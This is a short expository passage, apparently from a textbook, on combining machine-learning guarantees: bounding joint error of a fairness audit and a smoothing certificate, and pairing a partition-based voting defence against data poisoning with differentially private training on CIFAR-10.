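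The chances of error are easier to combine. If a fairness audit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong and a randomized smoothing certificate has at most a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5.1%. But this bound covers only the two original claims, so it doesn't guarantee fairness under attack.

Some guarantees are compatible. The voting method of Levine and Feizi uses each record to train only one of many networks. If the developer trains every network with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and independent noise, the whole group also satisfies ε = 1, because a record can affect only one network. An inserted record can still change at most one vote, so the guarantee against poisoning also holds.

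Accuracy is the difficulty, because dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 images among 250 networks leaves each with about 200. In the formula for convex problems, the loss due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of records, so it would be 250 times as large for each network as for one trained on all the images. Voting could average out some of the errors, but networks trained privately on so few images would probably learn very little. The two proofs are compatible here, and the main obstacle to using them together is the amount of data.
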